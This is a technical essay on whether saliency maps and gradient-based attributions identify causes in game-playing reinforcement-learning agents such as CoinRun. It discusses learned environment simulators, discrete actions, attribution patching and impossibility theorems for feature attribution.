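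Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a transformer, and differentiated the estimated value of each action with respect to the pixels of every earlier frame. Even in the fully visible games, a significant share of the total gradient fell on the first two-thirds of the episode. This happened with every memory design and in every game, although a connection in each network let information bypass memory entirely. They call this spread of gradient to early frames value smearing. Ismail and colleagues found roughly the reverse, so whether gradients fade or spread depends on the trained network.

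A smeared map could be noise in the attribution method. To test whether the agents depended on old frames, Wang and colleagues replayed recorded episodes and added noise to a single earlier frame. This changed the later action values relative to one another, and sometimes which action had the highest value. Noise makes a frame look unlike anything in training, so they also shuffled the first few observations, leaving each image intact. The later action values changed again, and this time only memory could have carried the effect. The replays confirm that old frames influence these agents, but they don't test whether the pixels highlighted in the maps matter.

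## Tracing a feature through the environment

When an agent presses a light switch and the room lights up, its visual features change because of its own action. *Saliency as causality* uses this case to explain why backpropagation through an agent's network misses some causes of a feature. The gradient can go back from a visual feature to the image of the lit room, and through the hidden state to earlier images. It can't reach the press, because part of the route from the press to the feature is in the room, outside the network.

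### The total derivative

A dimmer is easier to differentiate than a switch. Suppose the agent's hidden state is a single number $h$, which is also the feature of interest. The agent turns the dimmer according to $h$, sees the brightness it has set, and updates $h$ (the numbers are invented):

$$a_t = 0.8\,h_t, \qquad o_{t+1} = a_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = 0.1\,h_t + 0.5\,o_{t+1}$$

The total derivative adds the path inside the network to the path through the action and the environment:

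$$\frac{d h_{t+1}}{d h_t} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial o_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial o_{t+1}}}_{\text{action and environment}} = 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The gradient inside the agent is 0.1, a fifth of the total. It can also have the wrong sign. If the dimmer worked in reverse, $\partial o_{t+1}/\partial a_t$ would be $-1$ and the total would be $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$, but the gradient inside the agent would still be 0.1.

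The figure of 0.1 correctly measures what memory contributes when the observation stays fixed, but it is the wrong figure for predicting how the feature would change if the agent's earlier state had been slightly different.

The relative gap grows with time. Over two steps the total derivative is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, while the path through memory alone contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The path through the environment at both steps contributes 0.16, and the two paths that use memory at one step and the environment at the other contribute the remaining 0.08. If the analyst treats every action as a constant during backpropagation, only the 0.01 is left. Subtracting it from the total gives 0.24, the contribution of all paths that pass through the environment at least once.

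In this example, the room keeps no record of earlier settings. A real light, however, stays on after someone presses the switch, so an agent that has forgotten the press can still see that the light is on 20 steps later.

### External memory

The lit room and CoinRun's velocity squares are both examples of what *Saliency as causality* calls external memory. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of a CoinRun agent, says it used a non-recurrent network to avoid visualizing several frames at once. This removed the memory inside the network, but the agent's actions could still affect its later inputs through the game.

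Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, gave a related idea a formal definition. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some different observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before. They prove that if a history $H$ contains an artifact, a history $H'$ with one observation fewer gives just as much information about the next observation:

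$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H) = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H')$$

They then tested whether artifacts reduce the memory an agent needs. Their agents searched for a goal on a 13 by 13 grid and saw only the nine cells around them. When the shortest path to the goal was visible, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than an agent with 64 did without that path. Other paths helped only in some cases.

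The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it showed the agent where to go rather than recording what the agent had done. In another of their experiments, the path forms as the agent moves, which is closer to the light switch. The definition of an artifact doesn't mention actions either. If a red light always follows an amber one in a game, the red light is an artifact, but the gradient through the agent's actions is zero if the agent can't affect the lights. Their test also compares separately trained agents of different sizes, so it can't show which earlier action drives a feature in a single trained agent. To find that action, an analyst needs the factor $\partial o_{t+1}/\partial a_t$.

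### A simulator around a frozen agent

*Saliency as causality* describes an attempt to obtain that factor for a recurrent CoinRun agent. The page is an undated, unfinished draft. It lacks several figures and all the statistics for its main experiment, and one finding is given only as some directions "appear to correspond to XYZ".

The draft lists no authors, and its list of contributions is still template text. The likely authors are the six people named in slides for a matching project, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*: Lee Sharkey (who presented the slides), Max Chiswick, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco. The slides date from 2021 or later, since they cite work from that year. Koch and Langosco also worked on the study that moved CoinRun's coin.

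The researchers built their simulator as a variational autoencoder (VAE), with each whole rollout as one example. The VAE's encoder compresses an example into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the example from that vector. Training also keeps the latent vectors close to a simple random distribution, so that new vectors sampled from it decode into plausible examples.

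The decoder contained the trained agent, whose weights stayed fixed, and an environment simulator, whose weights changed during training. The simulator was an LSTM with 1,024 units, followed by a shallow convolutional network that drew the frames. To produce a rollout, the two networks took turns:

- The simulator draws a frame.
- The agent reads the frame, updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
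- The simulator receives the action, updates its own state and draws the next frame.

Every step in this loop is a neural-network computation, so backpropagation can start at a feature and go back through the current frame, the simulator, the previous action and the agent's earlier hidden state.

With the agent inside the decoder, the simulator could learn to ignore the actions it receives. For example, if the agent always jumps at buzzsaws, the simulator could learn to draw a jump whenever a buzzsaw is near. Its frames would look right, but $\partial o_{t+1}/\partial a_t$ would be zero. To check for this, the researchers replaced the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a fixed rule that always jumped right. They report that the game's dynamics stayed roughly realistic in all cases. This suggests that the simulator responds to actions, but the draft includes no measurements.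 A simulator can also respond to large changes in behaviour while getting the effect of one particular action wrong.

### Rollouts optimized for a feature

The researchers could now search for rollouts that strongly activated a feature. They held both networks fixed and adjusted the latent vector by gradient ascent. Rupprecht and colleagues had done the same for single Atari frames.

According to Sharkey's slides, the researchers maximised and minimised the agent's value estimate. They did the same with the difference between its value estimate in the second half of the sequence and the first, which produces rollouts where the agent's prospects improve or worsen. They also searched for rollouts with a chosen sequence of actions, and for rollouts that activated one neuron in the hidden state.

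Most single neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers turned to directions. The draft is inconsistent about how they found these directions. It explains principal component analysis and states that this is the method used, but then reports that rollouts optimized for "ICs", the usual abbreviation for independent components, look more meaningful. The slides plot hidden states along the top three principal components.

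The choice between principal and independent components affects the later results, because principal components are at right angles to each other, while independent components can overlap. A reader who doesn't know which method the researchers used can't tell whether a score for a buzzsaw direction also includes part of a box direction.

An optimized rollout can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that gradients through an inaccurate simulator can steer an agent towards behaviour that works only inside it. The same applies to a search over latent vectors. If the simulator can draw a shape that never occurs in the game but activates the agent's buzzsaw feature, gradient ascent will tend to find it.

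### Attribution to whole behaviours

With the simulator in place, the researchers computed the gradients of the features with respect to the observations, and of the agent's actions with respect to both the observations and the hidden state. They projected the hidden-state gradients onto the feature directions, as described in the previous section.

They also wanted to explain behaviours that last for several steps, such as jumping onto an island in the middle of a chasm. They propose to describe a behaviour by the typical activity of the simulator and the typical action logits at each step, averaged over many examples. The draft has no formula, but one way to score how closely a rollout matches the behaviour is

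$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \bar{e}_k \cdot e_{t+k} + \bar{y}_k \cdot y_{t+k} \right)$$

where $e_{t+k}$ is the simulator's activity at step $t+k$, $y_{t+k}$ contains the action logits, and the bars mark the averages. The gradient of $S$ with respect to a pixel or a hidden-state direction then gives its contribution to the whole behaviour.

This score mixes what the agent does with where it is. Suppose brightening the island raises the environment part of $S$ by 0.9, because the scene now looks more like a typical chasm island, but leaves every action logit unchanged. The island then gets a score of 0.9 for a behaviour it didn't influence. Computing the gradients of the two parts separately would reveal this.

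Averaging also causes a problem when the examples differ in timing. If half the agents jump at step 3 and half at step 5, the average contains two weak jumps, which matches neither group. Aligning the examples at the jump would help, but the analyst would then have to decide which moment defines the behaviour. The draft names the chasm-island example but leaves its description blank, so there is no result to judge the method by.

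### Swapping the buzzsaw and box directions

The researchers tested their interpretations by changing the agent's hidden state. Whenever it moved in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the box direction instead. If $u$ is a unit vector for the buzzsaw and $w$ is one for the box, a simple version of this swap is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + (u \cdot h)\,w$$

If the swap makes the agent's network represent a buzzsaw as a box, which is safe to land on, the agent should try to land on it. The researchers report that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often after the swap. A note in the draft proposes a bar chart of deaths by buzzsaw with and without the swap, but the draft doesn't give the numbers.

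Even with the numbers, the result would need a comparison, because any large change to the hidden state might make the agent clumsy and more likely to hit buzzsaws. Moving the state by the same amount in a random direction would show how many deaths come from disrupting the hidden state in general. Removing the buzzsaw direction without adding the box direction would show whether the agent treats the buzzsaw as a box or just fails to notice it.

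The formula leaves some of the buzzsaw signal in place if the directions $u$ and $w$ overlap. After the swap, the reading along $u$ is $(u \cdot h)(u \cdot w)$, so if $u \cdot w = 0.5$, half the signal remains. Principal components are orthogonal, so $u \cdot w$ is zero and the swap removes the signal completely.

The draft's description of a second swap doesn't match its explanation of the result. The researchers write that they replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for an open chasm, and that the agent then fell into chasms much more often, as if it expected to land on an island. But that swap should make an island look like an open chasm to the agent. Their explanation fits the opposite swap, which would make an open chasm look as if it contained an island. This may be a writing error, but it's unclear which swap they made without the code or the statistics.

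A successful swap would be evidence that the buzzsaw direction affects behaviour. It wouldn't validate the gradients through the environment, because a swap needs only forward passes. An analyst could find the directions from recorded hidden states and do the swap in the real game, without a simulator.

### Gradients through discrete actions

CoinRun's actions are button presses, and there is no such thing as a slightly different button. To see what this does to the gradient, suppose the agent can either jump or do nothing. It jumps with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(l)$, where $l$ is the jump logit. A later feature equals $z_1$ if it jumps and $z_0$ if it doesn't. The feature's average is $p z_1 + (1-p) z_0$, and its derivative is

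$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{dl} = p(1-p)(z_1 - z_0)$$

With $z_1 = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the derivative is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely ($l = 0$) and about 0.105 when $l = 2$. But if the agent always takes its most likely action, the feature is 0 for every negative $l$ and 1 for every positive $l$. The derivative is then 0 everywhere except at $l = 0$, where it doesn't exist. A saliency map would show no influence through the action, even though the action determines the feature's value.

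*Saliency as causality* describes rollouts that use the most likely actions, but also refers to passing gradients through action sampling, without explaining how the two fit together. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, uses the chosen action in the forward pass and treats it as a smoothly varying probability $p$ in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is $p(1-p)$ multiplied by the simulator's derivative with respect to the strength of the action.

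That slope should equal $z_1 - z_0$, but training a simulator only on whole button presses doesn't ensure that it will. For example, suppose one simulator computes the later feature as $a$ and another as $a^2$, with $a = 1$ for a jump and $a = 0$ for no jump. Both predict the game perfectly, but their slopes are 1 and 2 if the agent jumps, and 1 and 0 if it doesn't.

An analyst can avoid the slope altogether by using the likelihood-ratio formula, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms use for training:

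$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{dl} = \mathbb{E}\left[ z \, \frac{d \log \pi(a)}{dl} \right]$$

The likelihood-ratio formula requires the agent's own probabilities and the observed value of the feature, but no derivative of the environment, so it works in the real game. However, its estimates are noisy, and an analyst using it to explain one frame might have to replay that moment many times to get a stable answer. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *SuperMimic* that gradients through a learned simulator vary much less over short horizons.

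Following only the most likely actions also leaves out much of what an agent does. If the preferred action has a probability of 0.9 at each of ten steps, the agent takes it every time in only about 35% of rollouts. The researchers acknowledge that their simulations may exclude a large share of important behaviour.

### Accurate predictions with inaccurate gradients

The CoinRun simulator made visible mistakes, even though the researchers had made its task easier by giving every level a black background. In some rollouts, play continued after the figure reached the coin, so a gradient from a later feature would pass through events that can't happen in the game. The researchers thought CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated dynamics, was too hard for a model of this size to simulate, although they didn't finish training a simulator for it.

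Removing every visible mistake wouldn't be enough. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, gives a short counterexample. If the true environment computes $F(z)$ and the simulator computes

$$\hat{F}(z) = F(z) + \varepsilon \sin(z/\varepsilon^2)$$

the prediction is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, but the derivative can be wrong by $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a simulator whose predictions are accurate to within 0.01 can have a slope that is off by 100.

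*Dual-Frontier* (2026) contains a similar proof for choices between actions. In the true environment, one action reaches a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability $0.5 - \varepsilon/2$. An arbitrarily small error in the learned probabilities can reverse the order of the two actions, so the simulator favours the wrong one. Conversely, if a simulator gets a transition completely wrong but nothing after that transition affects reward, the policy gradients are still exact. For attribution, an error matters only if it lies on a path to the chosen feature, so a badly drawn cloud is harmless unless the feature responds to clouds.

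This mismatch occurs in trained models too. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) compares ways to initialise simulators of simple physical systems, and measures errors in their predictions and derivatives separately. For a cart balancing a pole, one method gave more accurate predictions and another gave more accurate derivatives. An analyst who picked the simulator with the better frames could therefore get worse saliency maps.

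Small errors in the derivative also multiply over time. If a simulator overstates the derivative by 5% at each step, the gradient is about 1.5 times too large after 8 steps and 4.8 times too large after 32. Chen compared gradients from a learned simulator of a humanoid robot with reference gradients from a conventional physics engine. Their correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 over one step, 0.80 to 0.89 over eight, and low over 32.

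Dang and Edelkamp (2026), in *Trust What Repeats*, made a more detailed check on the same kind of robot. They used a learned simulator to compute the total derivative of the return with respect to the robot's actions over 64 steps, which includes each action's effect on later ones. They then set the physics engine to the same starting state, shifted the actions slightly along and against the gradient, and measured how much of the predicted change in return occurred. They also applied the same shifts inside the learned simulator. The table groups the results by gradient size relative to the median.

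| Gradient size (multiples of the median) | Share of predicted change in the physics engine | Share of predicted change in the learned simulator | States where the physics engine's change had the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 1 to 3 | 81% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 to 10 | 48% | 94% | 91% |
| 10 to 30 | 12% | 43% | 76% |
| Above 30 | 1% | 4% | 65% |

Between 3 and 10 times the median, the gradient describes the learned simulator well, but the simulator misrepresents the physics. Above 10 times the median, the gradient no longer describes even the learned simulator, because it holds only for changes smaller than the ones tested. Comparing a gradient with the effect of a small change inside the same simulator therefore can't detect all the errors.

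Fewer than 0.5% of the rollouts had gradients above 30 times the median, but these gradients made up 22% of the total gradient magnitude. An analyst who averages saliency maps over many rollouts, or looks for the moments with the strongest attribution, could therefore end up studying mostly cases where the simulator is wrong. A state's difficulty was a poor guide to which gradients to distrust. Among gradients of 3 to 10 times the median, the simulator was slightly more reliable in states where the robot tracked its target badly.

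These figures are for the return of a robot with continuous actions, but the same kind of check would work for a hidden feature of a CoinRun agent. An analyst could replay a level with the same actions up to a chosen step, change one action, and compare the change in the feature with the change that the simulator predicts. Since CoinRun's actions are discrete, this tests the effect of a whole button press, and the analyst would still have to compare that effect with the gradient.

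### Simulators since the draft

The researchers expected that a more modern architecture could simulate CoinRun better than their LSTM, and later work supports this. *Jasmine* (2025) is an open codebase for training simulators from video. It reproduces an earlier CoinRun experiment ten times faster than previous code, and after one change to how the network receives actions, its generated rollouts faithfully simulate the game. However, the simulator learns latent actions from unlabelled video, so to put a trained agent in the loop, an analyst would have to map the agent's nine buttons to those actions or retrain the simulator on recorded button presses.

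Liao and colleagues trained a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements by backpropagating through 32 steps of a learned simulator. After three hours of training on one GPU, it outperformed a controller that had taken seven days to train on 128 GPUs. The simulator's prediction error over eight steps stayed roughly constant as the library of movements grew from 1 hour to 264 hours.

Their design avoids two of the problems with the CoinRun draft. The robot's actions are joint positions, which vary continuously, and its policy is deterministic, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a sampled button press. The simulator also predicts the probability that the episode has ended and gives less weight to everything after that point. A similar weight could stop play after the coin from affecting a CoinRun gradient.

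Long horizons remain difficult. A critic estimates the reward after step 32, so the simulator only has to be accurate until then. But a critic trained on reward can't estimate the activation of a buzzsaw feature 100 steps later. When Liao and colleagues extended the horizon from 64 steps to 128, training took nearly three times as long to reach the target return, and the final result was worse.

*Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz et al., 2026) extended the method to a simulated body with 700 muscles. Its simulator uses the known rule for muscle activation and a trained network to predict the rest. CoinRun's velocity squares could be handled similarly, because the rule that turns speed into a shade of grey is known. After training, refining each action with a few steps of gradient ascent through the simulator reduced the average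 position error by 26%. The gradients must therefore have pointed in a useful direction, although this doesn't show that they were the right size.

All four robotics groups, including Chen's and that of Dang and Edelkamp, built their simulators to train policies, and none of them used the gradients to interpret an agent's features. Liao and colleagues hold the simulator fixed while they improve the policy, and the CoinRun researchers did the opposite. Policy training can also tolerate errors that would spoil an attribution, because each update averages over thousands of rollouts and new data from the physics engine can correct a bad update. Dang and Edelkamp got better policies by shrinking any gradient larger than ten times the median. Doing the same to a saliency map would dim it but leave the same pixels highlighted.

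## Whether a gradient identifies a cause inside the network

When the pixels of a buzzsaw light up in a saliency map, it is natural to conclude that the buzzsaw made the feature rise. The argument for this conclusion, which the title of *Saliency as causality* sums up in three words, runs as follows:

- A network is a causal system with no unknown parts. Each activation is a fixed function of earlier ones, and an analyst can set any of them to any value and recompute the rest.
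- The gradient of a feature with respect to an input is the effect of a very small intervention on that input, divided by the size of the intervention.
- Inputs with large gradients are therefore the causes of the feature.

Within a single forward pass, no hidden factor can explain why two variables in a network are related, because the code and the weights contain every influence. By contrast, a doctor who finds that people taking a drug are healthier has to ask whether something else, such as income, explains both. But the known variables in a network are pixels and activations, not objects such as buzzsaws, so the analyst has to decide which change to the pixels counts as removing a buzzsaw.

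The claim about gradients is true by definition wherever the derivative exists. It doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose scores aren't derivatives.

The gradient still doesn't show that the buzzsaw caused the feature to be high. Calling the buzzsaw the cause usually means that the feature would have been low without it, but the gradient only describes how the feature responds to a tiny change in a pixel, not to the removal of a whole object.

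### Small changes and whole objects

The coin and the wall in the two-cue feature, and the cue in the saturated gate, mattered a great deal but had almost no gradient. An input can also have a large gradient without contributing to the feature's current value. Suppose a feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.6)$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of a buzzsaw pixel and $x_2$ is the shade of a velocity square. With no buzzsaw ($x_1 = 0$) and $x_2 = 0.5$, the feature equals 0.1. Its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is 2, so the gradient map is brightest at an empty patch of the image. Adding a buzzsaw there would raise the feature, as the gradient indicates, but a missing buzzsaw can't have produced the 0.1.

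An exact intervention on one input at a time can also miss redundant inputs, as when removing only the coin left the two-cue feature unchanged. Changing inputs in pairs would reveal such cases, but a CoinRun image has 4,096 pixels and therefore more than 8 million pairs. In practice, the analyst has to guess which inputs are redundant with each other, usually from knowledge of the game.

Larger changes to the input are also hard to interpret. If an analyst paints a black square over the buzzsaw, the network receives an image unlike any in its training data. The feature's activation may fall because the buzzsaw is gone, or it may change in response to the black square. A tiny change keeps the image close to a real frame but reveals little about what removing the object would do.

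In a game, the best way to remove a buzzsaw from the input is often to have the engine draw the same moment without it, so that every pixel changes as it would in play. For a hidden activation, the analyst can substitute the value that the network computes on another real frame. This is more realistic than setting the activation to zero, but it still mixes activations from two frames. One channel may carry the value for an empty platform while its neighbours still carry the values for a buzzsaw, a combination that may never occur naturally.

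Path methods such as integrated gradients deal with saturation, but their paths pass through unrealistic images. Direct intervention avoids approximation because the analyst makes the change and reruns the network, which takes one forward pass per change.

### Inputs that always appear together

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) reports that attributions for a CoinRun agent sometimes had the wrong sign. In one frame, the channel that detects buzzsaws had a positive effect on the value at one position and a negative effect at the next. The paper offers collinearity as a best guess, meaning that some inputs nearly always occur together, so training can't determine how much weight each should have.

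They illustrated this with the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

| In view | Change in value, 1 + 1 network | Change in value, 3 − 1 network | Occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
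| Neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 | No |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 | No |

In this simplified case, the two networks give the same output for every training input, as would any network whose two weights add up to 2. A penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, would favour the even split, since $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and $3^2 + (-1)^2 = 10$, but nothing in the game itself would.

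The wall's negative score accurately describes the 3 − 1 network. Painting out the wall would raise the network's value estimate by 1 point, and the plain gradient, integrated gradients and direct intervention all agree because the example is linear. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent has learned to regard walls as dangerous, because the weight of −1 only corrects for the excessive weight on the coin.

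A better gradient can't fix this, because the gradient is already correct. A level that separates the coin from the wall does help, such as those that Langosco and colleagues made by moving the coin. With a wall in view and no coin, one network's value goes up and the other's goes down.

### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

Researchers who study language models have measured how far gradients and interventions disagree. Their exact test is activation patching. They run a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, replace one component's activation $a$ with its value $a + \delta$ from the other input, and record the change in some output $M$:

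$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

A large model has so many components that testing each one separately is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the two activations:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

With zero as the replacement value, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

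Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error of this estimate to the curvature of $M$. They correct it by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass is enough to compute the new term. For large changes, they divide the patch into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each.

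For example, if $M(a) = a^3$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2, the true effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. The gradient at the start is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. Adding the second-order term, which is also 3, gives 6. Splitting the patch into two steps and using both terms at each step gives 6.75, reducing the error from 1 to 0.25. In general, with $K$ steps, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

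Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some of their results. In the names task, the model has to identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

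| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path average, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | | |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

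Attribution patching's error ranged from 7.4% to 68.7% across all 14 cases. The one-step correction reduced the error in every case except Pythia's names task, where it more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. On the facts task, the path average had an error of 63.9%. With enough points, it should converge on the true effect, so this error suggests that the gradient changes very abruptly along the path, or that the estimate and the measurement differ in some other way.

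Estimates with large errors in size can still partly preserve the ranking of effects. In GPT-2's names task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest true effects. But one head that ranked 7th by true effect ranked only 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. An analyst who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

Most of the error came from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Whether a unit is saturated is therefore a poor indicator of whether its attribution is accurate.

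The second-order correction can fail in an agent built from ReLUs, because such a network is linear between kinks and its second derivatives there are zero. In the small network from the first section, setting the buzzsaw pixel to zero raises the value by 0.7, while the gradient predicts 0.8. The second-order term is zero, so it neither corrects this error nor reveals it. The L2 pooling in the 2020 CoinRun agent adds some curvature, but the kinks remain. A path average can detect the kinks because it samples the gradient on both sides of them.

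There is a cheaper way to use path averages than integrating separately for each component. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a method that moves the whole input gradually from $x^*$ to $x$, averages the gradient with respect to a component at $T$ points, and multiplies by the total change in that component from $u^*$ to $u$:

$$(u - u^*) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\right|_{x^* + \frac{i - 0.5}{T}(x - x^*)}$$

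where $m$ is the output being measured. The points lie at the middle of each interval, which makes the error of the numerical average shrink as $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. But every other component changes along the way too, so even a perfect average may not equal the effect of patching $u$ alone.

Taking a single gradient at the midpoint also helps, even without a full path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that, at most of the places it tested, midpoint gradients came closer than starting-point gradients to the effects of patching a network's whole state. It also explains why starting-point gradients can mislead when a network uses attention. An attention weight $\alpha$ controls how much a transformer takes from one stored item, and a small weight becomes large only when the underlying score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. If $\alpha = 0.001$, a rise of that size (6.9) brings the weight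 to about 0.5, but extrapolating from the gradient at the start gives only 0.008. An agent that looks up past observations through attention could have the same problem as the saturated gate.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't necessarily remove these errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tended to recur across prompts, often with the same sign. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. An agent's channels may behave similarly. If they do, averaging a saliency score over thousands of frames would make it more stable but not more accurate.

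Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, they measured a representative sample of neurons exactly and shifted the estimates for unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they based the shift on errors in the largest estimates, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

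Correcting averages over many prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79% in factual completion but raised it by 52% in one names task.

These measurements come from language models, so the percentages may not carry over to game-playing agents. Analysts also need the estimate less for a small agent, because they can patch each feature directly. Patching the 32 channels in layer 2b of the 2020 agent one at a time takes 32 forward passes per frame, and patching the 16 directions that NMF found takes 16.

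### An impossibility theorem

Attribution patching is designed to estimate the effect of a specific intervention. Integrated gradients divides the difference in a feature's value between an input and a baseline among the parts of the input, but analysts often use the scores to answer other questions, such as whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores can be useless for such questions.

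Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others.

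The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output depends on input $x_j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The user has to decide between two possible behaviours, for example rising and falling, from the attribution scores alone. There are two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values extending beyond $\delta$ on either side, and the baseline has some probability of lying in that range but more than $\delta$ away.
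- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour near $x_j$ and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours.

Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the same probability for the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then any decision rule satisfies

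$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The idea behind the proof is visible with a single input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Now take two functions that both start at 0 and pass through 0.5 at the input:

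- One rises in a straight line to 0.4 at $x = 0.9$, then continues upwards with slope 1.
- The other rises in a straight line to 0.6 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with slope −1.

Both get a score of 0.5, but a slightly larger input raises one and lowers the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any score and any local behaviour.

So for the CoinRun agent, a negative integrated-gradients score for a buzzsaw channel doesn't establish that slightly more activation would lower the value. The plain gradient does measure this. In the example, it is 1 for one function and −1 for the other, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can detect local sensitivity perfectly if the changes are small enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, because common attribution methods recover their behaviour exactly.

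The theorem also doesn't change what the scores mean under completeness. In the one-input example, 0.5 is exactly how much the output would fall if the input returned to the baseline. The theorem concerns a guarantee for every model in the class, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for a particular trained agent.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attribution scores predicted if the output would rise or fall, and if it would change much at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data but was also close to guessing on images. Its reliability for tiny changes evidently didn't extend to a 10% change in a single pixel.

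Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose an output can't change faster than its input, the input can vary by 0.05, and the analyst wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01. According to their formula, testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and finds the effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n$$

Five tests give 92%. The number of tests needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and the estimate for ten pixels is about 20,000 tests to pass 90%. Such testing is feasible for a small agent if the analyst already suspects a few pixels, but not for searching a whole image.

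### Randomizing the weights

A more basic requirement is that an attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the map again. They randomized all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing anything specific to the trained network.

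The plain gradient of a linear function $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map. However, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. They also ran a test with a second network trained on shuffled labels. They compared maps using measures such as the rank correlation between pixel scores.

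*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and produced different maps for a random network. A plausible reason is that when a picture has a single object on a plain background, the object's edges may stand out whatever the weights are. CoinRun frames could cause the same confusion because the figure is always in the centre.

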